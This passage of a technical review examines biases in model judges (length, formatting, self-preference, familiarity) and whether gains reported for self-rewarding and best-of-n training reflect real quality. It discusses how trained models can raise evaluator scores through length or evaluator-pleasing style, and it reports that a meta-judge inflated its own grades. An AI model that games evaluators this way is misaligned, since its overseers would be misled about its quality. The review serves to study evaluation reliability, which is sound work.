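Dubois and colleagues added a small penalty on φ to the regression so that entrants couldn't raise their corrected scores by cutting weak answers to a few characters and having the losses attributed to length. GPT-4 answers altered this way had a plain win rate of 3.7%, which the correction raised to 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it. The penalty makes the regression attribute results to the system first and to length only afterward. The corrected score of a system that always writes long answers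 may therefore still include much of the credit for length.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspected such a case in their own results. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on answers written by a stronger model, and its responses grew by an average of 1,883 characters. Its length-controlled win rate rose by 7.0 points, more than they expected from its results on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers. On one version of that benchmark, it improved by an average of only 0.5 points over the training run.

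This evidence is at best suggestive, because the two benchmarks test different skills and the model may also have learned a style that the judge scores higher. Extra length did not reliably raise the length-controlled win rate either. Another of their models wrote 12,669 more characters per answer, and its rate fell by 22.3 points.

The problem is most likely to affect systems trained toward long answers. These can include self-rewarding models, whose answers tend to get longer from round to round. A best-of-n system is less likely to be affected because it chooses among answers from the unchanged model. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest prompting a system for shorter or longer answers when its lengths do not overlap with the baseline's. A histogram of d would show whether this is necessary.

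### Tastes that a length correction leaves in place

Setting d to zero does not remove the effect of lists, headings or a confident tone on the judge's score. If a system uses them in most answers, the judge's preference for them becomes part of θ<sub>m</sub>, the system's general advantage, and remains in the corrected win rate. If longer answers also contain more lists, the length term captures some of the lists' effect, but answers of equal length can still differ greatly in style.

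A judge that is neutral about length can still have other strong preferences. Skywork did not favor longer answers on SciArena, but it penalized additional citations far more than people did. All four judges gave more weight than people did to content missing from the rival answer and to a wide spread of cited sources. The researchers then altered the reference lists of ResearchQA answers without changing the text. Wrong publication years or scrambled titles made every judge 5.9 to 20.1 points less likely to choose an answer. But a false past year reduced an answer's chances more than an impossible future one, so more obvious errors did not always bring larger penalties. In the original answers, people penalized mismatches between the text and its reference list, while none of the judges reliably did.

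Dubois and colleagues note that their regression could include further terms, for example for lists. Researchers would have to identify and count each added feature, which is easier for headings than for a confident tone. Each feature would also need its own overlap, which a system that puts headings in every answer lacks. Removing a preference that people share can also make a judge worse. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained a reward model to favor lists less, its disagreement with people on that feature rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because its original preference had matched theirs.

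People can also care more about presentation than model judges do. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,038 votes from 779 people who had submitted their own data-analysis tasks and compared two complete reports without knowing which models had produced them. Three model judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro, then evaluated 500 of the pairs. People chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, while the judges did so 56.7% of the time on average. People also chose the report with more pages 11.3 points more often than the judges did, but the difference for word count was only 2.9 points. The judges were more likely than people to choose the analysis with more tool calls (steps in which the model ran code or used another program) and more generated files.

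Noise in the human votes would have moved the human rate toward 50%, so it cannot explain the result for figures. It could explain part of the result for tool calls, where people chose the response with more calls 60.6% of the time and judges did so 67.9% of the time.

In the full set of human votes, the report with more words won 68.3% of the time. Extra words no longer had a clear effect once Sun and colleagues accounted for the competing models and eight other features, including running time, figures and tables. More figures and tables still improved a report's chances. Correcting for word count alone could therefore penalize longer reports for an effect that comes from their figures.

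In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. People chose the more correct report in 40.5% of these pairs, and the individual judges chose it in between 67.6% and 78.4%. It is hard to tell from this difference whether the people or the judges were biased. The judges had themselves decided which report was more correct, so their choices partly restate their own ratings. However, a person looking for the main finding may miss a statistical error, so people's votes may differ from what careful users would have chosen.

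### Length and format among answers from one model

Most of the comparisons above involve answers from different models or deliberate rewrites. Best-of-n chooses among answers from one model, which probably differ less in style. For example, if a model uses a numbered list in all sixteen of its replies to the tenant, a selector's bias toward lists cannot affect the choice.

The earlier formula also predicts that the chosen answer will be longer by k(n) · r · sd(L) on average, where L is length and r is the correlation between length and the selector's score within a prompt. If we assume r = 0.3 and sd(L) = 200 characters, choosing among sixteen answers adds 1.77 × 0.3 × 200 = 106 characters. A selector with a noticeable preference for length might therefore raise the average length by only a sentence or two.

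One pair of entries on the AlpacaEval leaderboard shows a change of about this size. Samba-CoE-v0.2's responses averaged 1,469 characters without best-of-16 and 1,578 with it. Its plain win rate rose from 21.8% to 27.0%, and its length-controlled win rate from 27.6% to 31.5%. Controlling for length reduced the gain by a quarter, from 5.2 to 3.9 points. This is only one system, and the remaining 3.9 points could partly reflect other preferences that the selector and evaluator share.

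A pick-the-longest baseline tests the role of length more directly. It selects the longest of the same n answers, and the same evaluator scores these selections and the best-of-n answers. If the baseline produces most of the best-of-n gain, length alone could account for most of that gain.

*Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) reports this baseline for five Llama models, with 30 sampled answers per prompt. A separate judge, Prometheus 2 7B, selected the best-of-n answers, and GPT-4o evaluated the results. The paper compares both methods with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token.

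On AlpacaEval 2, picking the longest answer lowered the length-controlled win rate by 3.5 points on average, while best-of-n raised it by 1.7 points. The longest answer did worse than greedy decoding for all five models. This suggests that best-of-n did more than find long answers. But the length-controlled score is designed not to reward length, so it cannot show how well the longest answers would have done on the ordinary win rate.

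MT-Bench has no length correction, so it shows the effect of length more clearly. Compared with greedy decoding, picking the longest answer lowered the average grade by 0.04 points out of 10, and best-of-n raised it by 0.13. But for Llama 2 13B, the longest answer gained 0.13 points and best-of-n 0.18. For Llama 2 70B, the gains were 0.09 and 0.15. Length alone could therefore account for more than half of the best-of-n gain for these two models, although differences this small are uncertain with only 80 questions. For the other three models, the longest answer scored below greedy decoding.

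Best-of-n selection hardly changed formatting in Wu and colleagues' tests with two Llama 3 models. 30.2% of greedy answers and 30.8% of best-of-n answers contained no list, so the gains from selecting with Prometheus did not come from choosing more lists. However, the sampling temperature was only 0.3, which keeps answers to the same prompt fairly similar. A higher temperature would give a selector more variation in format to select from.

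## Do model judges favour their own kind of text?

Some model judges favour their own answers or those of related models, while others are neutral or favour the competing answers. Where careful studies find a preference, it is usually 3 to 12 percentage points. Much of this preference cannot affect self-selection, because the same model writes all the candidates. A preference for familiar wording can still affect the choice, since some of a model's answers use more familiar wording than others.

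### When a high self-rating is correct

A strong model may be right to prefer its own answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using mathematics, multiple-choice and programming questions with known answers. Eleven models each compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The models that solved more problems also chose their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82 on the three benchmarks.

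On pairs where exactly one answer was correct, the strongest models were usually right when they picked their own. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer to a problem from MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it was right 96.6% of the time. But when the other answer was the correct one, it still picked its own 86% of the time.

Both figures can be true because a strong model's answer is rarely the wrong one. Suppose its answer is the correct one in 960 of 1,000 such pairs. If the model picks its own answer in 912 of those 960 pairs and in 34 of the other 40, it is right in 912 of the 946 pairs where it picked its own answer, or 96.4%.

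Even the 86% does not show that Qwen favored text because it was its own. A model that misunderstands a problem when solving it will probably misunderstand it again when judging, and may then prefer any answer that contains the same mistake.

### Subtracting the quality of the answers

For open-ended requests, researchers need another estimate of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes the DBG score, which is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate that "gold" judges give the same answers. The gold judgments combined the votes of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and agreed with people on 74 of 100 sampled pairs.

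In one comparison with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5-72B's answers had a win rate of 52.3% when Qwen was the judge, 50.0% when Llama was, and 54.5% under the gold judges. Qwen rated its own answers higher than Llama did, but this does not show self-preference, because the gold judges rated them higher still. Qwen's DBG score, which is its own figure minus the gold judges', was −2.2 points.

Small models had far higher DBG scores than large ones, with 41.7 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version. But a judge that cannot tell good answers from bad can get a high score without favoring itself. Suppose the gold judges prefer a weak model's answers only 8% of the time. If the model picks at random, it will choose its own answers 50% of the time, and its DBG score will be 50 − 8 = 42.

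Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, allow for differences in how judges use the scale. Leaving out terms for the overall average and the quality being rated, their regression is

judge's score = δ<sub>j</sub> + β<sub>j</sub> · human score + γ<sub>j</sub> · [own answer] + λ<sub>F</sub> · [relative's answer] + error

The brackets equal 1 if the description inside them applies and 0 otherwise. δ<sub>j</sub> measures how lenient judge j is, and β<sub>j</sub> measures how strongly its scores follow the human ones. The self-preference estimate γ<sub>j</sub> is the extra score the judge gives its own answer compared with an equally good answer from an unrelated model.

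They fitted this statistical model to 5,364 answers from nine models, each rated by three people. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored themselves, with 90% confidence intervals that excluded zero. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B underrated itself. The effects were around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, which is enough to reverse a close comparison between two strong models.

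Noise in the human ratings could explain part of this pattern. It makes β<sub>j</sub> too small, so the regression undercorrects for quality and γ<sub>j</sub> includes some of a strong model's real advantage. This would make strong models appear to favor themselves and weak ones to underrate themselves, roughly as observed. The raters' average Krippendorff's α was low, at 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But all three raters agreed 81% of the time, and the results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet persisted when ratings from other language models replaced the human ones.

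### Comparing a judge with unrelated judges

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (*PRIMEAPE*, 2026) used 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, each judged by one person. They calculated how much more often a judge preferred a related model's answers than people did, and subtracted the same figure for six unrelated control judges. The table gives the result in percentage points, averaged over five criteria, including relevance and naturalness.

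| Judge | Author of the answers | Excess preference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini | +5.3 | 3.9 to 6.7 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4 | +11.0 | 8.8 to 13.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini (itself) | +10.0 | 8.4 to 11.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 | −7.0 | −8.7 to −5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +7.6 | 5.3 to 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3 Opus | +6.3 | 5.0 to 7.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B (itself) | −3.2 | −5.6 to −1.1 |
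| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3 70B | +5.3 | 3.7 to 7.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | −1.3 | −4.1 to 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3 70B | +6.2 | 4.5 to 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | +5.3 | 3.0 to 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 70B | +5.2 | 2.6 to 7.8 |

Nine of the twelve combinations are clearly positive. Only two of the twelve have a model judging its own answers, and one of those is positive and the other negative. The preference is larger for overall quality (5.7 points on average) and naturalness (5.3) than for safety (1.7).

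Each figure is calculated as (judge − people) − (controls − people). If both brackets cover the same pairs, the human verdicts cancel and only the difference between the judge and the control judges remains. The table therefore cannot show a bias that all the judges share.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead looked for pairs of equally good answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded answers from 20 models to 100 AlpacaEval prompts, and two answers counted as equal if their average grades differed by at most 0.25 points out of 10. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones in both orders. The bias score is the share of these pairs in which the model chose its own answer both times, minus the share of pairs written by two other models in which it chose a designated answer both times.

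Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest score, at 0.307 (95% interval 0.259 to 0.350). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at −0.229.

The subtraction seems to remove only inconsistency, although Yang and colleagues argue that it removes general preferences in style. The baseline includes each pair of third-party answers twice, with each answer designated once, so it equals half the share of consistent verdicts whatever style the judge favours. If a judge favours lists and also writes them, that preference will count as self-preference in its score.

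### How much is ordinary error?

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most reported self-preference is ordinary misjudgment. They start with pairs in which the judge's own answer is worse, and measure the probability that the judge chooses it anyway. They then replace that answer with another model's answer that also lost to the same rival, and measure the probability again. The difference between the two probabilities is the excess preference for the judge's own text.

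This control removes the whole effect for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge. On AlpacaEval, it gave its own worse answers a 49.8% chance of winning and other models' worse answers almost exactly the same chance. Its high DBG score therefore probably reflects an inability to judge.

Across 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference to this kind of error. The percentage depends on their definition of self-preference, which is all the probability that a judge gives to its own worse answer. Even an impartial judge makes mistakes, so most of that total was never likely to be bias. The remaining 10.4% can still be noticeable. On AlpacaEval, the excess was 4.9 points for Qwen2.5 7B, 11.9 for Qwen2.5 32B and 22.9 for Gemma 2 9B.

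The control may also remove some bias that matters for questions about shared bias. The replacement answers can come from the judge's own model family, and if the judge favours their familiar wording as much as its own, the subtraction cancels that preference. The result then measures how much more the judge favours its own text than other models' text, not how much it favours familiar text in general.

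Later studies only partly support the sceptical conclusion. The PRIMEAPE results were obtained with control judges instead of control answers, and still show self-preference in most combinations. Yang and colleagues also find clear self-preference in several capable models, although their quality grades come from two other language models. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the size of the bias. Raw self-preference figures are far too high, but some judges remain biased after each of these corrections.

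### Recognition, familiar wording and labels

The idea that judges favor text they recognize as their own goes back to Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's 2024 study of news summaries. They found that models better at identifying their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. This correlation does not show that recognition causes the preference, since a distinctive style could make a summary both easier to identify and more appealing to the model that wrote it.

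When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with their control, the preference reversed. GPT-4 was 17.8 points less likely to choose its own worse summary than another model's on one news dataset, and 22.8 points less likely on the other. These estimates come from only 59 and 104 summaries, respectively, but they leave little support for the idea that models generally prefer text they recognise as their own.

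*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) proposes that judges prefer familiar text, whoever wrote it. The paper measures familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each successive token. A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model, so a judge that prefers predictable text would appear to prefer its own.

Their best-known figure is a bias of 0.520 for GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena conversations. This is the difference between how often GPT-4 agreed with people when they preferred its answer (94.5%) and when they preferred the other answer (42.5%).

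This measure can be large even without bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in about 88% of these pairs. Suppose GPT-4's answers were always better by the same margin, and that people and an impartial judge each picked them 88% of the time, with independent errors. The judge would agree with people in 88% of the cases where they chose GPT-4 and in 12% of the others, giving a measured bias of 0.76.

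The evidence on familiarity is more convincing. Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with people's. Four of the six judges whose perplexities they could compute favored low-perplexity answers clearly more than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, these four chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers, so authorship itself seemed to add little. Newer Llama models also favored low-perplexity text more than people did.

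A rewriting experiment in *Beyond the Surface* also suggests that wording matters. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in each pair in the same "attractive" style, which cut the DBG score of Llama 3.1 8B from 18.7 to 7.2 points. But the rewriting may also have improved the weaker model's answers, which would lower the DBG score even for a judge that chose at random.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each make 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The same ten models then graded the selections on a 7-point scale, with their sources hidden. Every model chose from the same prewritten sentences, so a judge could not identify its own selections by their phrasing.

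In the raw scores, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than others' and a small Qwen model rated its own 0.90 points lower. After adjustment for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, the average self-preference among eight judges was +0.003 points (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06). This average excludes two judges that gave nearly every selection one of two adjacent scores. Including them raised the estimate to +0.181, although the average effect was not significant in a statistical model that let it vary by judge. The effect differed widely between judges in that model, so an average near zero does not mean that every judge was neutral.

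Labels had a much clearer effect. Calling a selection "your own selection" rather than the work of "another language model" raised its score by 0.43 points, whether or not the label was true. In a similar test with 90 research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.20 points out of 10 but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

The labels experiment is compatible with the familiarity explanation for ordinary text, because it removed the differences in wording that familiarity would act on. For ordinary judging with hidden authorship, a preference for familiar text is currently the best-supported explanation. Labels matter when a prompt tells the judge who wrote what.

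### Related models and shared training data

If judges prefer familiar text, they should also favor models that write like them. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters* with four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Judges from each family compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. No judge evaluated its own answers.

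Their method shows that differences in answer quality can easily be mistaken for favoritism, or hide it. Qwen judges gave Qwen answers an average of 0.620 points per comparison, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie. Judges from other families gave the same answers 0.544, so the excess from sharing a family was only 0.076. Comparing Qwen judges' scores for Qwen answers with their scores for other families' answers (0.460) gives a larger gap of 0.160, because it also reflects the quality of Qwen's answers. For Yi, the weakest family, that comparison gives −0.004, which suggests no bias, while comparing scores across judges gives 0.076, the same as for Qwen.

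All four families showed a positive preference after this correction:

| Family | Extra support from its own judges | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.084 | 0.056 to 0.111 |
| Yi | 0.076 | 0.050 to 0.103 |
| Qwen | 0.076 | 0.050 to 0.102 |
| Llama | 0.034 | 0.007 to 0.060 |
| Average | 0.067 | 0.053 to 0.084 |

Human verdicts were available for 248 pairs, and controlling for them did not reduce the effect. However, the two human raters agreed on only about two thirds of the pairs they judged, so the control could have missed some differences in quality. The model judges were also unreliable, since swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons. The analysis counts these cases as ties, which would hide any family preference in them.

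The judges gave tokens in text from their own family a typical probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference in predictability to their regression, the family effect fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116 on a log-odds scale. They do not conclude that familiarity causes 61% of the preference. Some other feature of the text could make it both more predictable and more likely to be preferred by the judge.

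Training data can also link a judge to a model it evaluates. Preference leakage is a judge's bias toward a model trained on text generated by the judge itself, by a model it was derived from or that was derived from it, or by another model in its family. The most direct case is when a developer trains a model on GPT-4's answers and then evaluates it with GPT-4, even if the trained model comes from another company.

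Chen, Wang and colleagues found that training two different models on the same data reduced self-preference in both. The models may have begun to write alike, which would make the other's answers almost as familiar to each judge as its own. Low self-preference therefore doesn't show that two judges are unrelated, since each may favour the other's text as much as its own because both have learned the same style.

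### Why authorship cancels but familiarity does not

In best-of-n selection, one model writes all the candidates, so a fixed bonus for its own text cannot change which one wins. Telling the model that all the candidates are its own may likewise raise the scores, but it gives no candidate an advantage.

A bonus for familiar wording differs between candidates. In an example with invented values and no noise, the model writes four replies to the tenant and judges them itself, adding 0.5 points to each for authorship and up to 0.8 points for familiarity.

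| Reply | Quality | Score with authorship bonus | Familiarity bonus | Score with both bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| B | 3.4 | 3.9 | 0.5 | **4.4** |
| C | 3.6 | **4.1** | 0.1 | 4.2 |
| D | 3.2 | 3.7 | 0.3 | 4.0 |

With only the authorship bonus, the model returns C, the best reply. C is 0.3 points better than the average reply, and the gain is also 0.3 by the judge's scores. With both bonuses, the model returns B, which is 0.1 points better than average. The gain by the judge's scores is 0.175, so about 57% of it is real.

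Unlike a fixed bonus, a familiarity bonus adds to the shared-bias term Cov(b<sub>t</sub>, s) in the earlier covariance formula. Suppose the bonus is unrelated to quality and has half its standard deviation, so that its variance is 0.25 when that of quality is 1. If the same judge does the rescoring, the real share of the measured gain is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. With a related judge whose familiarity bonus has the same variance and a correlation of 0.6 with the selector's, the share is 1/(1 + 0.15) = 0.87.

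The authorship bonus affects the result again when the evaluator compares the chosen reply with another model's answer. Suppose that answer has a quality of 3.6 and gets no bonus. An average reply from the tenant's chatbot has a quality of only 3.3, but the bonus raises its score to 3.8, so the evaluator prefers it. The chatbot's win rate could therefore exceed 50% before any selection had taken place, and someone who read that as evidence of improvement would be misled.

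The effect on the measured gain is much smaller if the study scores the system with and without selection against the same baseline. Suppose an evaluator prefers the system's reply with probability Φ(d/2), as in the earlier win-rate example. Choosing reply C instead of an average reply then raises the win rate from 44.0% to 50.0% without the authorship bonus, and from 54.0% to 59.9% with it. The bonus adds about 10 points to both win rates but hardly changes the gain.

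In AlpacaEval 2, the original judge also wrote the baseline answers, so any authorship bonus would count against the system being tested. In the same example, the win rate would rise from 34.5% to 40.1%. The judge would underrate the system but still report nearly the correct gain.

It is uncertain how strongly familiarity affects a judge's choice among one model's own answers, because Wataoka and colleagues and the family experiment used only pairs from two different models. As with style, answers from a single model probably vary less in familiarity, so familiarity would influence the choice less. Predictable answers may also be better on average, as Huang and colleagues found for some mathematics problems. In that case, part of the judge's preference for familiar answers would be a preference for quality.

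Training on self-selected answers weakens the same-author argument, because the trained model is no longer the same author as the original. If training concentrates the model's output on answers that were already likely, the original model and related judges may assign the new text higher probability. They could then score it higher without any improvement in quality, even if authorship itself does not affect their scores.

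## What do the reported gains from self-selection rest on?

The reported gains rest mostly on judgments by OpenAI's models. In each of the five papers from 2024 and 2025 discussed below, GPT-4 or one of its successors scored the final answers. Only two of the five added human ratings, on 50 or 60 prompts per comparison. A sixth paper, from July 2026, used benchmarks with their own scoring criteria. In some of these experiments, a separate judge model chose the answer, so they are only indirect evidence about self-selection.

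### Higher scores with longer answers

Yuan and colleagues reported the best-known early gain from self-selection in January 2024. The first of their three models had not yet trained on its own choices, so the gain is the difference between the first model's results and the third's.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Mean answer length (characters) | MT-Bench: mathematics, coding and reasoning | MT-Bench: other categories |
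|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.94% | 1,092 | 3.83 | 8.55 |
| Second | 15.38% | 1,552 | 4.05 | 8.79 |
| Third | 20.44% | 2,552 | 4.17 | 9.10 |

The win rate doubled while the answers became 2.3 times as long. The paper reports only the raw win rate because the length-controlled version did not exist yet.

Length could account for a rise of this size, according to a rough calculation with the later regression. GPT-4 Turbo's baseline answers average 2,049 characters. The first model's answers were about half as long as the baseline's, and the third's were about a quarter longer than the baseline's. If the difference in length has a standard deviation of 1,000 characters, a length coefficient φ of 0.7 is enough to raise the win rate from 9.9% to 20.4%. That value is plausible, given how much GPT-4 Turbo's win rate changed when Dubois and colleagues asked it for concise or detailed answers.

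Length explains the timing of the gains less well. From the first model to the second, answers grew by 460 characters and the win rate rose by 5.4 points. From the second to the third, answers grew by 1,000 characters, but the win rate rose by only 5.1 points. If length were the only cause, most of the rise should have come in the last step. Something else probably contributed to the first step, perhaps better content or a style that GPT-4 rates highly. The grading instructions give a point for an assistant's style, which favors the style of GPT-4's own answers.

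The table shows smaller gains in mathematics, coding and reasoning. On benchmarks with answer keys, the third model scored slightly lower than the first. It got 57.7% against 60.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 53.1% against 57.5% on the harder part of ARC, a science test. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to their training prompts, which contained little reasoning. But the results would look much the same if the model had mainly learned to present its answers better, so they don't show which explanation is right.

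The selection relied on Claude 2 as well as on the model itself. During training, the researchers saved a copy of the model every 200 steps. Claude 2 compared each copy's answers to 253 validation prompts with those of the previous copy, using AlpacaEval's judging prompt, and the researchers used the results to decide when to stop training. Claude 2 therefore helped choose the model that GPT-4 later scored using the same instructions. If both judges favored longer answers, this step would have favored copies that wrote more.

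Yuan and colleagues also ran a human evaluation, in which three of the authors compared each model's answers to 50 prompts with those of a baseline trained only on the human-written replies. The raters did not know which model had written which answer, and a majority vote decided each comparison. Later models beat the baseline by larger margins, which is the same ranking that GPT-4's verdicts produced.

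With 50 prompts, the standard error of a win share near one half is about 7 percentage points. GPT-4 gave the third model 62.5% wins and 9.8% losses against this baseline. If people judged the same way, that would be about 31 wins to 5 losses, which is too lopsided to be luck. But wins would rise only from about 25 for the second model to 31 for the third, which is well within the noise. The human check therefore supports the claim that self-rewarding training improved on the baseline, but gives little evidence on whether each round helped.

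The raters had also built the system, and they could probably have guessed which model wrote some of the answers, since the third model's answers were much longer than the first's. The paper acknowledges that using one language model for the reward and another for the evaluation "may require a deeper analysis than we have provided".

### Higher scores at constant length

The gains in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), which shares four authors with the earlier paper, are harder to explain by answer length. The paper starts with Llama 3 8B Instruct, fine-tuned on the same kind of human-ranked grading examples. In each of four rounds, the model writes seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and grades every answer eleven times, using the earlier paper's grading instructions. The best and worst answers become training pairs.

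The new element is a "meta-judge", the same model in a third role. It compares two gradings of one answer and picks the better grading, and the model then trains on those choices as well. The aim is to improve the model's judging along with its answers.

The researchers also added a rule to discourage long answers. They used the shortest of the answers scoring near the top as the preferred one, and the longest of those scoring near the bottom as the rejected one. The parameter ρ sets how close to the top or bottom score an answer must be, and ρ = 0 turns the rule off.

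The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, while the mean response length grew only from 1,899 to 2,003 characters. The plain win rate ended at almost the same level, 39.5%, so an increase in length can't have produced this gain.

The 22.9% starting score comes from the public leaderboard, but the researchers' own test of the same model gave 24.6%. Fine-tuning on the human-ranked examples raised this to 25.5% before any self-selection, so the four rounds of self-selection added 14.0 of the 16.5 points. The starting point matters more on Arena-Hard, where the score rose from 20.6% to 29.1%. It had already reached 24.2% after the fine-tuning, so self-selection added 4.9 of the 8.5 points. Each of these scores has a 95% interval of roughly ±2 points.

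The paper reports no human ratings of the answers. Its outside checks concern the judge, and the results are mixed.

In one test, the judge ranked seven answers by the starting model, and GPT-4 then compared the answers the judge ranked best and worst. Agreement with GPT-4 on these self-chosen pairs rose from 55.8% to 64.5%, counting ties as half. Another test used the 170 pairs of answers on which GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders. Agreement there went from 56.0% to 57.4%, which is no measurable change because the standard error with 170 pairs is almost 4 points. On human-ranked answers from another dataset, agreement went from 62.8% to 63.0%.

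The meta-judge preferred the grading with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% of the time by the second. Trained on these preferences, the judge raised its average grade for the same set of answers from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. When grades cluster near the maximum, answers are harder to tell apart. The researchers stopped training the judge after the second round.

### What can a weak judge teach?

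The paper's baseline, ordinary self-rewarding training without the meta-judge, is even more puzzling than the main result. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 35.5%, yet its final judge agreed with GPT-4 on only 53% of the pairs that GPT-4 chose, which is not clearly better than guessing.

The self-chosen pairs are more relevant to training because the training pairs also consist of a judge's best and worst answers. The next table shows each round's gain next to the agreement of the judge that selected that round's data.

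| Round of the baseline | Judge's agreement with GPT-4 on self-chosen pairs | Length-controlled win rate before and after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.7% | 25.5% → 26.9% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 55.2% | 26.9% → 30.4% | 3.5 |
| 3 | 54.9% | 30.4% → 34.9% | 4.5 |
| 4 | 61.1% | 34.9% → 35.5% | 0.6 |

The largest gains came from the judges that agreed least with GPT-4. Four rounds are too few to establish an inverse relationship, and agreement was measured on answers from the starting model rather than the model in training. But these results provide no evidence that the gains depended on how well the judge could rank individual answers.

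One explanation is that training averages over thousands of weak choices. Suppose some trait, such as opening with a direct answer, separates the two answers in 2,000 of the 5,000 pairs, and the judge prefers the answer with the trait 55% of the time. The standard error of that share is about 1.1 points, so the 5-point difference from an even split is very unlikely to be chance. DPO can learn the trait from this preference even though the judge is almost useless on any single pair.

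Averaging works only for traits that recur across prompts. A direct opening, a complete list of steps or a friendly tone can recur in thousands of answers. The correct notice period for the tenant's landlord comes up once, so other examples can't correct a judge's error about it. Training on a weak judge's choices should therefore change general writing habits more than factual accuracy. Some of those habits are real improvements, since many users want complete and direct answers, but others may only match GPT-4's preferences. A GPT-4 win rate counts both kinds as gains.

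The length rule can't explain the baseline's gain. In the baseline's first three rounds, ρ was 0, and the only stated restriction was a 2,500-character limit on preferred answers in the first round. The mean length still stayed between 1,940 and 1,983 characters.

Part of the gain may not require a judge. DPO on a model's own answers could change its output even if the preferred answers were chosen at random. Training on randomly ordered pairs would measure this, but *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* has no such control. It does report that the win rate after one round was 27.9% with the self-judge and 24.6% with a separate 34-billion-parameter reward model. The researchers suspect that the reward model favored long answers.

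### GPT-4 behind the selector

A selector can have links to its evaluator even when the evaluator never grades a training example. Ye and Ng (2024), in *Self-Judge*, trained small judge models without, as they put it, distilling GPT-4's scores. GPT-4 still entered at several points:

1. GPT-4 wrote reference answers to 30,000 instructions.
2. An open-weight model answered the same instructions and graded its own answers, with GPT-4's answers beside them for comparison.
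3. The researchers combined each grade with a measure of how close in meaning the answer was to GPT-4's. They set the weights so that the result best matched GPT-4's own scores on 150 examples.
4. A Llama 2 13B model then learned to predict the combined score without seeing the reference.

Much of the agreement between the open-weight models' grades and GPT-4's came from the reference answers. The average correlation was only 0.11 when the open-weight models graded their answers without the references, and 0.48 when they graded with them. GPT-4 used the same references when it graded, which would raise the agreement further.

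For the best-known result, WizardLM 13B generated 32 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, and a judge returned the one with the highest score. The judge was trained on the self-grades of a different model, Vicuna 13B. Ye and Ng picked this judge because it did best in two comparisons with GPT-4's scores, one of which ranked 95 models on AlpacaEval. So they chose the judge partly because it agreed with the evaluator, GPT-4, on the same benchmark they used for the test.

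With the combined judge, the plain win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.0% to 15.9%. A judge trained only on the self-grades did better, at 17.2%. A third judge, trained only on closeness in meaning to GPT-4's answers, reached 14.5%. Selecting for resemblance to GPT-4 alone therefore gained about 2.4 points, more than half of the combined judge's 3.9-point gain. GPT-4's answers were usually good, so some of this gain must reflect quality. But the evaluator was also a GPT-4 model and compared each selected answer with one by GPT-4 Turbo, so the result can't separate better answers from more GPT-4-like ones.

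The scores also imply that a 13-billion-parameter model choosing among 32 answers beats the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 15.8%. But on the first version of AlpacaEval, which compares answers with those of an older and weaker model, that version of GPT-4 scored slightly higher, 93.8% against 93.1% for the best of the three judges. Because the ranking reverses when the baseline changes, it is weak evidence of a general improvement.

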